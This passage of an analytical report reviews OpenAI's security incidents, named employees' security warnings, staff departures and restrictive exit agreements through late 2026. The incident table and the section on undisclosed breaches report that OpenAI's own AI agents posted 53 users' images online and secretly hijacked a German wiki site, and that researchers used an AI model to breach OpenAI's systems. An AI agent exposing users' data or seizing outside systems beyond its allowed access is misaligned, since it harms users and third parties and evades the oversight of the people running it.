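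After the Axios attack, OpenAI had started installing protections against this kind of malware, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI said in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, dated 13 May 2026, that the new settings would have prevented the download. Large companies normally roll out such changes in stages, and five weeks is not long, but OpenAI knew about the weakness and had not finished fixing it.

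The TanStack attack is also relevant to the complaint about the monorepo, because the malware got into some of the repositories that the two employees could access. OpenAI mentioned several repositories in its statement, which fits its later claim that not all of its code is in one place, but did not say whether the monorepo was one of them.

### How the incidents compare

| Incident | Attacker | Route | Target or exposed material | Who made it public |
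|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum hack, early 2023 | A private individual, OpenAI believed | Internal messaging systems; method unpublished | Employees' discussions of AI technology | The New York Times, about 15 months after staff learned of it |
| ChatGPT bug, March 2023 | None | Library bug, set off by a change to OpenAI's server | Customers' conversation titles and payment details | OpenAI, within four days |
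| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Suspected China-based group | E-mails carrying malware | Employees' computers; the attempt failed | OpenAI, about five months after a tip |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Unidentified | Phishing text message at a supplier | Customers' names, e-mail addresses and account details | OpenAI, one day after receiving the affected data |
| Axios library, March 2026 | North Korean group, according to Google | Malicious version of a library | Certificate for signing Mac apps, probably not copied | OpenAI, after ten days |
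| TanStack, disclosed May 2026 | Unidentified | Malicious package on two employees' devices | Credentials in code repositories | OpenAI; it gave no date for the intrusion |
| Leaked images, disclosed September 2026 | None; OpenAI's own agents | Agents posted them online | 53 images from ChatGPT users | OpenAI; it withheld the date of posting |

The forum hack is the only one of these seven cases in which outsiders are known to have taken research secrets, and the only one that OpenAI did not announce itself. These facts are probably related. When customers' data leaks, the company has to contact the customers, and somebody will post the message online. When a signing certificate is at risk, millions of people have to update an app and will want to know why. A company that loses research notes can keep quiet because it doesn't need anyone outside to do anything.

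OpenAI's disclosure of the SweetSpecter attack is a partial exception, because the company could have kept that attack secret too. But the attack had failed, and reporting that the e-mails were blocked made the company look good.

So the lack of any announced theft of research since 2023 is weak evidence that none has occurred. The public knows about the forum hack because two people talked to a newspaper. If they had stayed silent, the table would contain only leaks of customer data, a failed attack and two incidents with third-party software, and OpenAI would seem to have kept its research safe.

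Blame for these incidents is hard to divide between OpenAI and its suppliers. Only the Mixpanel breach took place entirely on another company's systems. The ChatGPT bug and the two attacks of 2026 also involved outside code, but OpenAI's own accounts say that its server change, a misconfigured process and two devices it had not yet protected played a part. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these details, since without them readers would have had little reason to blame anyone but the libraries' developers.

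### Undetected and undisclosed breaches

A breach may be missing from the table because OpenAI knows about it but has said nothing, as with the forum hack until July 2024, or because OpenAI never noticed it.

OpenAI's AI agents have been involved in both breaches and data exposures. Seetharaman and colleagues reported that in several cases the company did not notice its agents' improper actions for months, and that outside researchers uncovered many of the incidents first. One person briefed on the matter estimated in mid-September 2026 that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents, and the number kept rising as staff went through old logs. In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

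A company might be bad at tracking misbehaving agents but good at catching hackers. However, OpenAI ran these agents itself and had logs of what they did, while a foreign intelligence service might not leave such records.

*Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (Jungco, 2026) describes how friendly researchers reached OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours in September 2026. They told the company, but a hostile group that had found the same route first would have kept it secret and continued to use it, which is another reason to suspect gaps. There is no evidence that this happened, though a successful group would try not to leave any.

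The posts on OpenAI's *Security* page from 4 August to 30 September 2026 include no further supplier breach, but the last of them is about a "coordinated model-distillation campaign". Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities this way by asking it many questions. This loss would not count as a breach, because the competitor doesn't have to break into anything.

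The table is also a poor basis for comparing OpenAI with other companies. A company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will have a longer list of incidents than one that does neither, and a company with a product as popular as ChatGPT will attract more attacks than most. Rivals have also had security problems. Fiegerman notes that American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in March 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm.

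The forum hack is the most relevant of the seven incidents to the former employees' reaction to the recorder. Executives told staff about it, and it involved the kind of information that a recorder in a conference room might pick up. Anyone who remembered the hack had good reason to think that OpenAI's secrets could get out. But it was weak evidence about whether a colleague would plant a microphone, and none of the seven incidents is known to have involved a disloyal employee.

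On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents of AI misbehaviour, saying that it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The executives who judged the forum hack in 2023 applied nearly the opposite standard. But the framework, as Seetharaman and colleagues describe it, covers what AI agents do, so it would not obviously oblige OpenAI to tell the public if another human hacker stole its researchers' discussions.

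## Security warnings from named employees

Four former employees have described OpenAI's security or its working habits under their own names, unlike the two people who revealed the 2023 forum hack. Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders criticised the company in 2024, Calvin French-Owen wrote a mostly friendly essay about it in 2025, and Will DePue posted a remark on X that Reuters quoted in November 2026. Their accounts are easier to assess than those of Reuters's five unnamed sources, because readers know roughly when each of the four left and, in most cases, why.

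### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI for about a year and had earlier worked at the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to Fortune (2025). He was on the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems that might outwit their human supervisors.

Several months before OpenAI dismissed him, he wrote an internal memo about its security. He told Patel in their June 2024 interview that he had thought the security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or "key algorithmic secrets", meaning the methods a company uses to train better models. According to his account in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful. He said he also sent it to a couple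 of board members after the unidentified security incident a few weeks later.

*Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) gives a different order of events, in which the forum hack prompted the memo. If Aschenbrenner has the order right, he was warning of trouble before it happened.

NDTV quotes him as saying that within days it became clear leaders were "very unhappy" he had gone to the board, which had apparently "hassled leadership about security". The human resources department then gave him an official warning. By his account, the memo led directors to ask questions, but the word "apparently" suggests that he heard about those questions from someone else.

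Aschenbrenner was not on the security team. He could see how his colleagues handled research secrets, but was less able to judge whether OpenAI's technical defences would hold against a foreign intelligence service. He wrote the memo before he was warned or dismissed, so a grievance over either cannot have influenced it. The public knows the memo mainly through the interview, which he gave after he was dismissed.

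### Why OpenAI dismissed him

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The Information reported that the reason was alleged leaking, and Morris, citing that report, wrote that the leak was to journalists. But Aschenbrenner told Patel that the leak was a "brainstorming document" he had written about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need in future, which he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback.

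Aschenbrenner said that he had removed sensitive material before sharing the document and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI at the time. By his account, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Aschenbrenner replied that the date was not confidential, because OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, within four years.

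That is a fair point, but a company might set a four-year deadline for a safety problem as a precaution, without expecting AGI by then. The line could therefore have told an outsider something new about OpenAI's internal plans, though a competitor probably could not have done much with it.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him that the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI told the New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. These statements may conflict less than they seem to. If managers saw the alleged leak as a second offence, both sides could be honest when OpenAI says it dismissed him for leaking and he says he would have kept his job without the first warning. The official warning was presumably in writing, so its text could show whether OpenAI had treated a message to its own board as misconduct.

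His account is also consistent with another explanation, that managers doubted his loyalty and might have wanted him gone even if he had never written about security. He said that before the dismissal a lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and security, whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. He was one of very few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

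OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the company had still not responded more than a week after the interview, but warned readers that they were hearing only one side. Companies often refuse to discuss individual dismissals, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence that the dismissed employee was right. His security warning could be correct whatever the reason for his dismissal.

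### His argument for locking down the labs

On 4 June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI was close. One chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, details his views on security. It is about American AI companies in general, so it is only indirect evidence about OpenAI.

He argued that AI companies have to protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets. He was not very worried about the weights of 2024 models, because a government that stole GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would gain little without knowing how it was made. But he thought protecting the weights of future models would take years of preparation, including new hardware and data centre designs. He considered protecting the secrets more urgent, because companies were already inventing the methods they would use to build AGI.

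Aschenbrenner wrote that better algorithms were improving the efficiency of computing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. At that rate, two years of stolen methods would be worth as much to a thief as a computing cluster ten times larger, and four years' worth as much as a cluster a hundred times larger. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on AI chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold. His estimate of the methods' value depends on his expectation that American companies would otherwise be years ahead. If Chinese researchers could find many of the same methods themselves, stealing them would be worth much less.

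He thought these secrets were badly protected. Thousands of people across the companies had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks or separation between projects. Companies kept material on online services that he considered easy to hack, and researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco. But he believed only dozens of people at a company needed to know how a particular breakthrough worked, so the company could vet them, separate them from other projects and monitor them closely.

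He cited quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade, as a precedent. People in the business had told him that they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because trading firms often make departing employees wait months before joining a rival, while California, where OpenAI is based, bars most agreements of that kind.

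He thought good corporate practice would be enough against ordinary industrial espionage, but not against a determined state. To protect against a state, he wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks, security clearances for researchers, and regular attempts by the National Security Agency to break in. He thought some of these measures could come only from the government.

Aschenbrenner also answered the objection that security would slow the companies down. If tighter security slowed each company by 10%, a single company might refuse to adopt it because its rivals would overtake it. He argued that the United States would still be better off if all of them adopted it, because keeping a lead that grows at 90% of full speed is better than having the whole lead stolen.

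The first half of this argument explains well why a company might neglect security even if its managers understand the danger. The second half assumes that thieves take everything without the measures and nothing with them. If theft without the measures would erase only a twentieth of the companies' lead, a 10% slowdown would do more harm than the theft. So the case for his measures depends on how much is being stolen, which outsiders don't know.

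He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. No such theft from OpenAI has become public, but he was worried about spies who are never caught, so the prediction is nearly impossible to check from outside.

The argument's urgency also depends on his expectation that AGI would arrive soon, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, wrote that the assumptions behind it needed more scrutiny. The case for basic precautions depends less on the date, because a company's methods can be valuable to a competitor even if AGI is decades away.

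Aschenbrenner later used the essay as the investment thesis for a hedge fund, so he has a financial interest in people believing that AI will be enormously important. He has much less to gain from their believing that AI companies are easy to steal from, and he had made that complaint inside OpenAI before he published the essay.

### William Saunders's testimony

Saunders was a member of OpenAI's technical staff for three years and left early in 2024. On 17 September 2024 he testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists the other witnesses, including Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member.

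Saunders (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and "steal the company’s most advanced AI systems", including GPT-4. He added that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously but had not prioritized its internal security.

According to Saunders, hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4, but only by getting around controls that did not work well enough. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a model, or that outsiders could have used the same vulnerabilities. Reuters reported a different fault, in which people with ordinary access to the shared code could see too many projects without getting around any controls.

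In his testimony, Saunders did not date the "long periods," describe the vulnerabilities or say whether he had reported them. He worked at OpenAI before and after the launch of ChatGPT, so some of the vulnerabilities might be as old as the earliest complaints in the Reuters article. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which suggests that at least one vulnerability existed fairly late in his time there.

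It is also unclear whether an engineer could have got a model's weights out of the company. Stealing them would have meant opening the file that contains them and then moving that large file out without anyone noticing. Saunders used the word "steal" but mentioned only the controls on access. If OpenAI was watching for large transfers, the risk was smaller than his sentence suggests.

He was well placed to know whether he could have got around the controls. The figure of "hundreds" is less certain, because it depends on how many colleagues had similar accounts and the skill to use them. An engineer could make a reasonable estimate of that number, though not as good as the security team's.

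Saunders had a reason to choose an alarming example. He was asking Congress to protect whistleblowers and require outside tests of AI systems, and he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. But he made a factual claim to Congress under his own name, and OpenAI had the records to contradict him. Knowingly lying to Congress can be a crime. His claim that such weaknesses existed therefore deserves considerable weight, and his claim about OpenAI's priorities somewhat less.

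Saunders expected the company to reply that it was improving. That same week, according to The Decoder, OpenAI introduced a Safety and Security Committee with wide powers to monitor safety measures for its models. Such a committee may help with later decisions, but its creation does not show whether hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4.

If Saunders was right, his account weakens one of the replies OpenAI gave Reuters in 2026, that the weights are not in the monorepo. Keeping them elsewhere is sensible, but it protects them only if engineers cannot get around the controls there. Saunders could see nothing after early 2024, however, and OpenAI may well have fixed the faults he knew about by 2026.

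Aschenbrenner and Saunders disagreed, at least in emphasis, about how much the loss of GPT-4 would have mattered. Aschenbrenner thought it would have mattered little compared with the loss of the methods behind it. Saunders used GPT-4 as an example of a general failure, but he was more concerned that a future AGI would be a valuable target for foreign thieves.

### Calvin French-Owen's essay

French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, after Saunders and Aschenbrenner had left. He had already founded a successful company. At OpenAI he worked on Codex, an AI tool that writes software. He left in June 2025, and on 15 July he published an essay about his year there. The essay confirmed two details that the Reuters sources later complained about, but it is not a warning about security.

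French-Owen mentioned OpenAI's "giant monorepo" to explain why the code looked odd, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes in *Reflections on OpenAI*. Engineers with ten years at Google had written some of it, and new PhDs had contributed throwaway experiments. Nobody enforced a common style. He also called the main server software "a bit of a dumping ground", according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos*.

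This supports the Reuters sources' description of the monorepo as dense and complicated. But some people with access to the code may not have been able to read all of it, because a company can restrict parts of a monorepo.

French-Owen also described OpenAI's dependence on Slack. "There is no email," he wrote, estimating that he had received about ten emails in his entire time there. Technical discussions and decisions that another company would spread across inboxes and meetings were therefore in one chat service, where an intruder with the right account could have learned a lot.

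But the essay also gives some evidence against the complaint that information was too widely available. Gizmodo, citing French-Owen's description, reports that OpenAI divided its discussions among several Slack workspaces with different permission levels and did not allow engineers to discuss their projects in detail outside the company. So by 2024 or 2025 OpenAI had some of the barriers that its critics wanted. The Reuters sources may have been thinking of an earlier period or considered these barriers too weak.

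French-Owen also wrote that he "regularly" saw news in the press that OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff. Gizmodo took this as a sign of how secretive the company was. It could equally be a sign of leaks, since probably not all of those stories came from authorised briefings.

OpenAI's growth would have made any system of permissions harder to run. The company had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen arrived and more than 3,000 a year later, when he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Managers had to decide what thousands of newcomers could see. French-Owen also found a "strong bias to action" at the company, where small groups started projects without asking permission and his own team launched Codex in seven weeks.

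French-Owen thought that OpenAI took safety more seriously than outsiders realised. According to TAO Daily's *Can speed and safety truly coexist in the AI race?*, he said that many people worked on it but "most of the work which is done isn’t published", and that OpenAI should do more to make it public. He saw more attention to practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, than to theoretical ones, such as an AI that seeks power.

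This is useful evidence about safety from someone who was inside the company, but it does little to answer the complaints about security. A company could employ hundreds of people to stop its chatbot from helping to make a weapon and still leave its research notes easy to steal. The item on his list closest to security is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. This attack targets OpenAI's products, but it can also give attackers access to the company if its staff use those products at work.

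French-Owen seems to have had no quarrel with OpenAI. Briefly's *Reflections on OpenAI*, a summary of his essay, says he left because he wanted a fresh start, and one reader on Hacker News remarked that former employees rarely describe their work so positively. Any bias probably ran in the company's favour, so he is a good source on the monorepo and the reliance on Slack, which he had no reason to invent and did not present as faults. His praise for the safety work is less reliable, since he was a product engineer and could not have seen all of it.

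### Will DePue's post

DePue, who resigned as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2026, said that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". He added that they care more about speed than about being secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries". Reuters gave no date for his remarks in the version of its article that AsiaOne reprinted.

The date of DePue's post is missing, and he could have written the quoted words before or after OpenAI announced the discovery of the recorder in October 2026. The post was a warning only if it came before the announcement. Otherwise, it was a comment on public news, and hindsight may have sharpened it.

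He was also writing about "AI leaders", not OpenAI alone. As an OpenAI researcher, he could have noticed whether managers there delayed projects to fix security problems, but he would have known much less about decisions at Google or Anthropic. He described no particular vulnerability in the quoted words, so an outsider has nothing in them to check.

The post can be read as an accusation or as an excuse. "Can't" suggests that competition leaves executives little choice, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument that a company loses by slowing down alone. Saunders had similarly told the Senate that the incentives to develop AI quickly applied to the entire industry. On this view, replacing OpenAI's managers would not help much, because their successors would face the same rivals.

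DePue's statement is too strong if taken literally, though. By August 2026 OpenAI had moved some of its production engineers, who could have been building products, to security work. A company can evidently give up some speed for security when the danger looks serious enough. DePue may still have been right about the earlier years, which he saw from the inside.

Reuters did not report why he resigned. He would have a reason to criticise management if he had left in anger, and might have a commercial motive if he had left for a competitor. Without that information, it seems best to treat the post as an informed opinion about priorities.

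### What was already public before November 2026

Reuters itself claimed only that "certain details" of the internal warnings were new. Much of the rest had already appeared under somebody's name:

| Claim in the November 2026 article | Earlier public statement by one of the four | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Staff took security concerns to leaders and the board | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Close, for one employee and one memo |
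| Foreign governments could obtain sensitive information with relative ease | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Close; his memo was about OpenAI and his essay about the whole industry |
| Management cared more about competition than security | Aschenbrenner, June 2024; Saunders, September 2024 | Close on priorities; Saunders wrote about OpenAI in particular |
| OpenAI kept most of its code in a monorepo | French-Owen, July 2025 | Close, but he did not call it a security problem |
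| Anyone with access to the code could see unrelated projects | None | Saunders described engineers getting around controls, which is a different fault |
| Research documentation was on Slack and GitHub | French-Owen, July 2025 | Partial; he described the reliance on Slack |
| Changes to testing tools did not always get a security review | None | No match |
| Staff raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch | None | Saunders was there at the time but gave no dates |

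DePue's post is not in the table because it may date from the weeks just before the article.

The matches are not all independent. Aschenbrenner and Saunders worked at OpenAI at the same time, and Saunders referred to the Superalignment team as "we", so they may have discussed the same weaknesses or learned of them from the same colleagues. Any of the four could also be among Reuters's five unnamed sources. If Aschenbrenner were one of them, his published account of the memo would not separately confirm that staff had warned the board.

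French-Owen's description of the monorepo is the least likely to be affected by this problem. Even if he also spoke to Reuters, he had published it sixteen months earlier, in an essay favorable to the company.

None of the four named employees made the complaint about testing tools. French-Owen came closest when he described small groups of employees starting work without asking permission, but he was explaining how OpenAI got things done so quickly.

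## Staff departures and the agreements that kept leavers quiet

Most people who left OpenAI with a public complaint were unhappy about AI safety, and few complained about security. The two groups are easy to confuse because both accused the company of moving too fast. Saunders raised both concerns. He resigned because he had lost faith in OpenAI's decisions about AGI, and months later he described its weak access controls to the Senate.

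### Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever

Jan Leike and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the Superalignment team together. Both left in May 2024. On 17 May, a few days after Sutskever announced his departure, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

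In his posts, Leike listed the subjects that he thought deserved much more of OpenAI's effort as it prepared for the next generations of models. Security came first, and the list also included confidentiality, monitoring, preparedness and societal impact. His resignation is weak evidence about security, because he gave no example of anything that was badly protected. But he was senior enough to see what the company's leaders spent time and money on, so his posts support the Reuters sources' claim about management's priorities much better than their claims about code and documents.

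Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman wrote a joint reply that dealt mostly with safety. They said OpenAI had helped pioneer the science of assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks and had kept improving its monitoring of abuse since releasing GPT-4. They also conceded that "the future is going to be harder than the past".

Sutskever made no complaint. In his farewell post, which Goldman and Kahn quoted, he said he was confident that OpenAI's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", although he had at first supported the board's removal of Altman six months earlier. It's hard to know how far to trust a friendly farewell from that month, because OpenAI's standard exit contract still banned criticism.

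On the day of Leike's posts, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into other research. The company had promised the team a fifth of its computing power in mid-2023. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If those figures are right, they support Leike's complaint about safety better than anything in his posts. They are not evidence about security, since a company can give a research team too little computing power and still protect its secrets well.

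### Other departures over safety

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, also quit in the spring of 2024, saying that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. That August he told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He suspected that other safety researchers had left for similar reasons, but could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

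Kokotajlo thought OpenAI shared too little of its research, while the security critics in the Reuters report thought outsiders could get at too much of it. Both complaints can be true, because a company can be strict about what its staff publish and still be careless about who can read its files. But Kokotajlo's complaint is not evidence of poor security.

Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced her resignation a few days after Leike's. She shared his concerns and added some of her own, including "documentation" and "policy enforcement", according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. She was describing how OpenAI made decisions and held people accountable. She does not mention theft or access in the quoted remarks, though documentation and policy enforcement could involve security. OpenAI's statement to Gizmodo was about its exit contracts.

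People who left later that year gave milder reasons. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish. OpenAI offered to support his work. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who also left, was troubled by how the workplace had changed since the departure of important colleagues and thought she could do more from outside, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

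Lists of safety departures often include John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, a safety leader who left that November. Changing jobs is weak evidence of a grievance, particularly where rivals compete hard for researchers.

### David Robinson

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that the company's "culture is broken" and repeated the phrase a week later in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

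Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of the essay, notes that he cited the attack on Hugging Face. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant and thought that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

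OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. This does not contradict Robinson's criticism, because he accepted that the company fixes problems after it finds them.

The argument would apply even more strongly to secrets, because a company cannot recover a lost training method by improving its safeguards afterwards. But Robinson's argument was about how models behave. Someone who has written 12 launch reports knows a lot about how much time the company allows for testing a model, but has no special reason to know who has access to which files.

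Robinson wrote in the essay that after three and a half years he was among the company's longest-serving employees. He must have joined in about the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT's launch. So by late 2026 only a small share of OpenAI's staff could remember how it protected its secrets before the launch, and a reporter asking about that period would have to rely heavily on people who had left.

### Departures over security

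No senior security official is publicly known to have resigned from OpenAI in protest over how it protected its secrets. Leike, Sutskever, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Robinson all worked on research, policy or safety. Aschenbrenner, who said his security memo contributed to his dismissal, was also a safety researcher.

No head of security is publicly known to have resigned in protest. That would have been much stronger evidence than any of these, so the lack of it counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. But security careers depend on discretion, and a head of security who left in anger might well tell nobody outside the company.

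In the clearest case of a departure over information handling, the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken its trust.

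According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI has not said what the information was or who received it, and the coverage included no statement from the researchers. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the company stopped a harmful leak, punished people who were trying to get a safety problem looked at, or did both. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation two days later.

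### The exit agreements

On the day Leike explained his resignation, Vox revealed the contract that OpenAI had been asking leavers to sign. It contained a non-disclosure provision, which protects confidential information, and a non-disparagement provision, which bans criticism even when the critic reveals nothing confidential. According to a passage from Vox's report quoted by Willison, the contract forbade leavers to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it.

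Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or signed it and then broke it, could lose all their vested (already earned) equity, which was often worth millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

The documents that Vox obtained also showed that leavers had 60 days to sign a general release if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases, the company gave them only seven days to accept the paperwork. When one former employee consulted a lawyer instead of signing, OpenAI warned that he could be excluded from future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, those occasional sales were the main way to turn equity into money, so excluding someone could make their equity nearly useless even if they kept it.

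Altman apologised on 18 May 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company.

Four days later Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the threat. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month before the story. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove Altman knew. OpenAI did not answer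 directly when Vox asked how the clauses had got there without his knowledge.

The company withdrew the terms on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it told former employees it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. It removed the ban on criticism from its standard contract and released former staff from the ban "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people are more likely to have negotiated mutual terms, so some of those who knew most may have remained under a ban.

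The agreements make former employees' silence before mid-2024 very weak evidence that they had no concerns. Vox found that most leavers gave in and signed. With millions of dollars at stake, they would probably have said nothing whether they thought OpenAI's security was terrible or excellent. The longest-serving employees, who knew about the years before ChatGPT, also tended to have the most equity to lose.

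The agreements did not silence everyone. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Leike criticised the company before it withdrew the terms. The agreements also do not show that leavers were withholding security complaints. But the growth in public criticism after May 2024 is poor evidence that OpenAI was getting worse, because criticising the company had also become much less risky.

The withdrawal did less to free former employees to talk about security than to make other criticisms, because they still had to protect confidential information. A safety researcher can explain a disagreement about priorities without revealing a secret, but an engineer can't show that an access control failed without describing it. That may be why Saunders told the Senate about vulnerabilities without saying what they were.

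### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter about these restrictions, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments had little oversight of them. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

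Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five of them, including Saunders, gave their names, and all five had left the company. The four who still worked there signed anonymously, which suggests that the company's change of contract had not fully reassured them.

The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

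They named inequality, misinformation and loss of control over AI as dangers, but not theft. They also complained that companies kept information about "the adequacy of their protective measures" to themselves, a phrase that could include security, but they gave no example of a weakness at OpenAI.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised this lack of detail. It found only one specific allegation in the accompanying New York Times article, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories would answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is still missing.

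OpenAI said it was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline had opened in April, before both the letter and Vox's report. It let employees complain to the company, but the signatories also wanted a way to raise concerns outside it.

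### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, the whistleblowers' lawyer asked the SEC to investigate and to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement.

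KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, lists four alleged violations. The agreements banned criticism with no exception for reports to the SEC. They also required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, to keep the agreements themselves secret, and to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

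The second allegation is the most relevant to security. If it is true, an employee who believed a foreign government could steal OpenAI's technology would have had to ask OpenAI before giving the FBI any confidential details. The contract might also have discouraged employees from reporting the 2023 forum hack after executives decided not to.

A law firm made these allegations on behalf of its clients, and the SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters or to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

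Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office gave reporters the letter, wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised contracts, the number of employees who had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and what they had hoped to disclose. A full answer would be better evidence than most of what is public, because it would show whether anyone had tried to report a security problem and whether the company had stopped them.

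### What employees may say now

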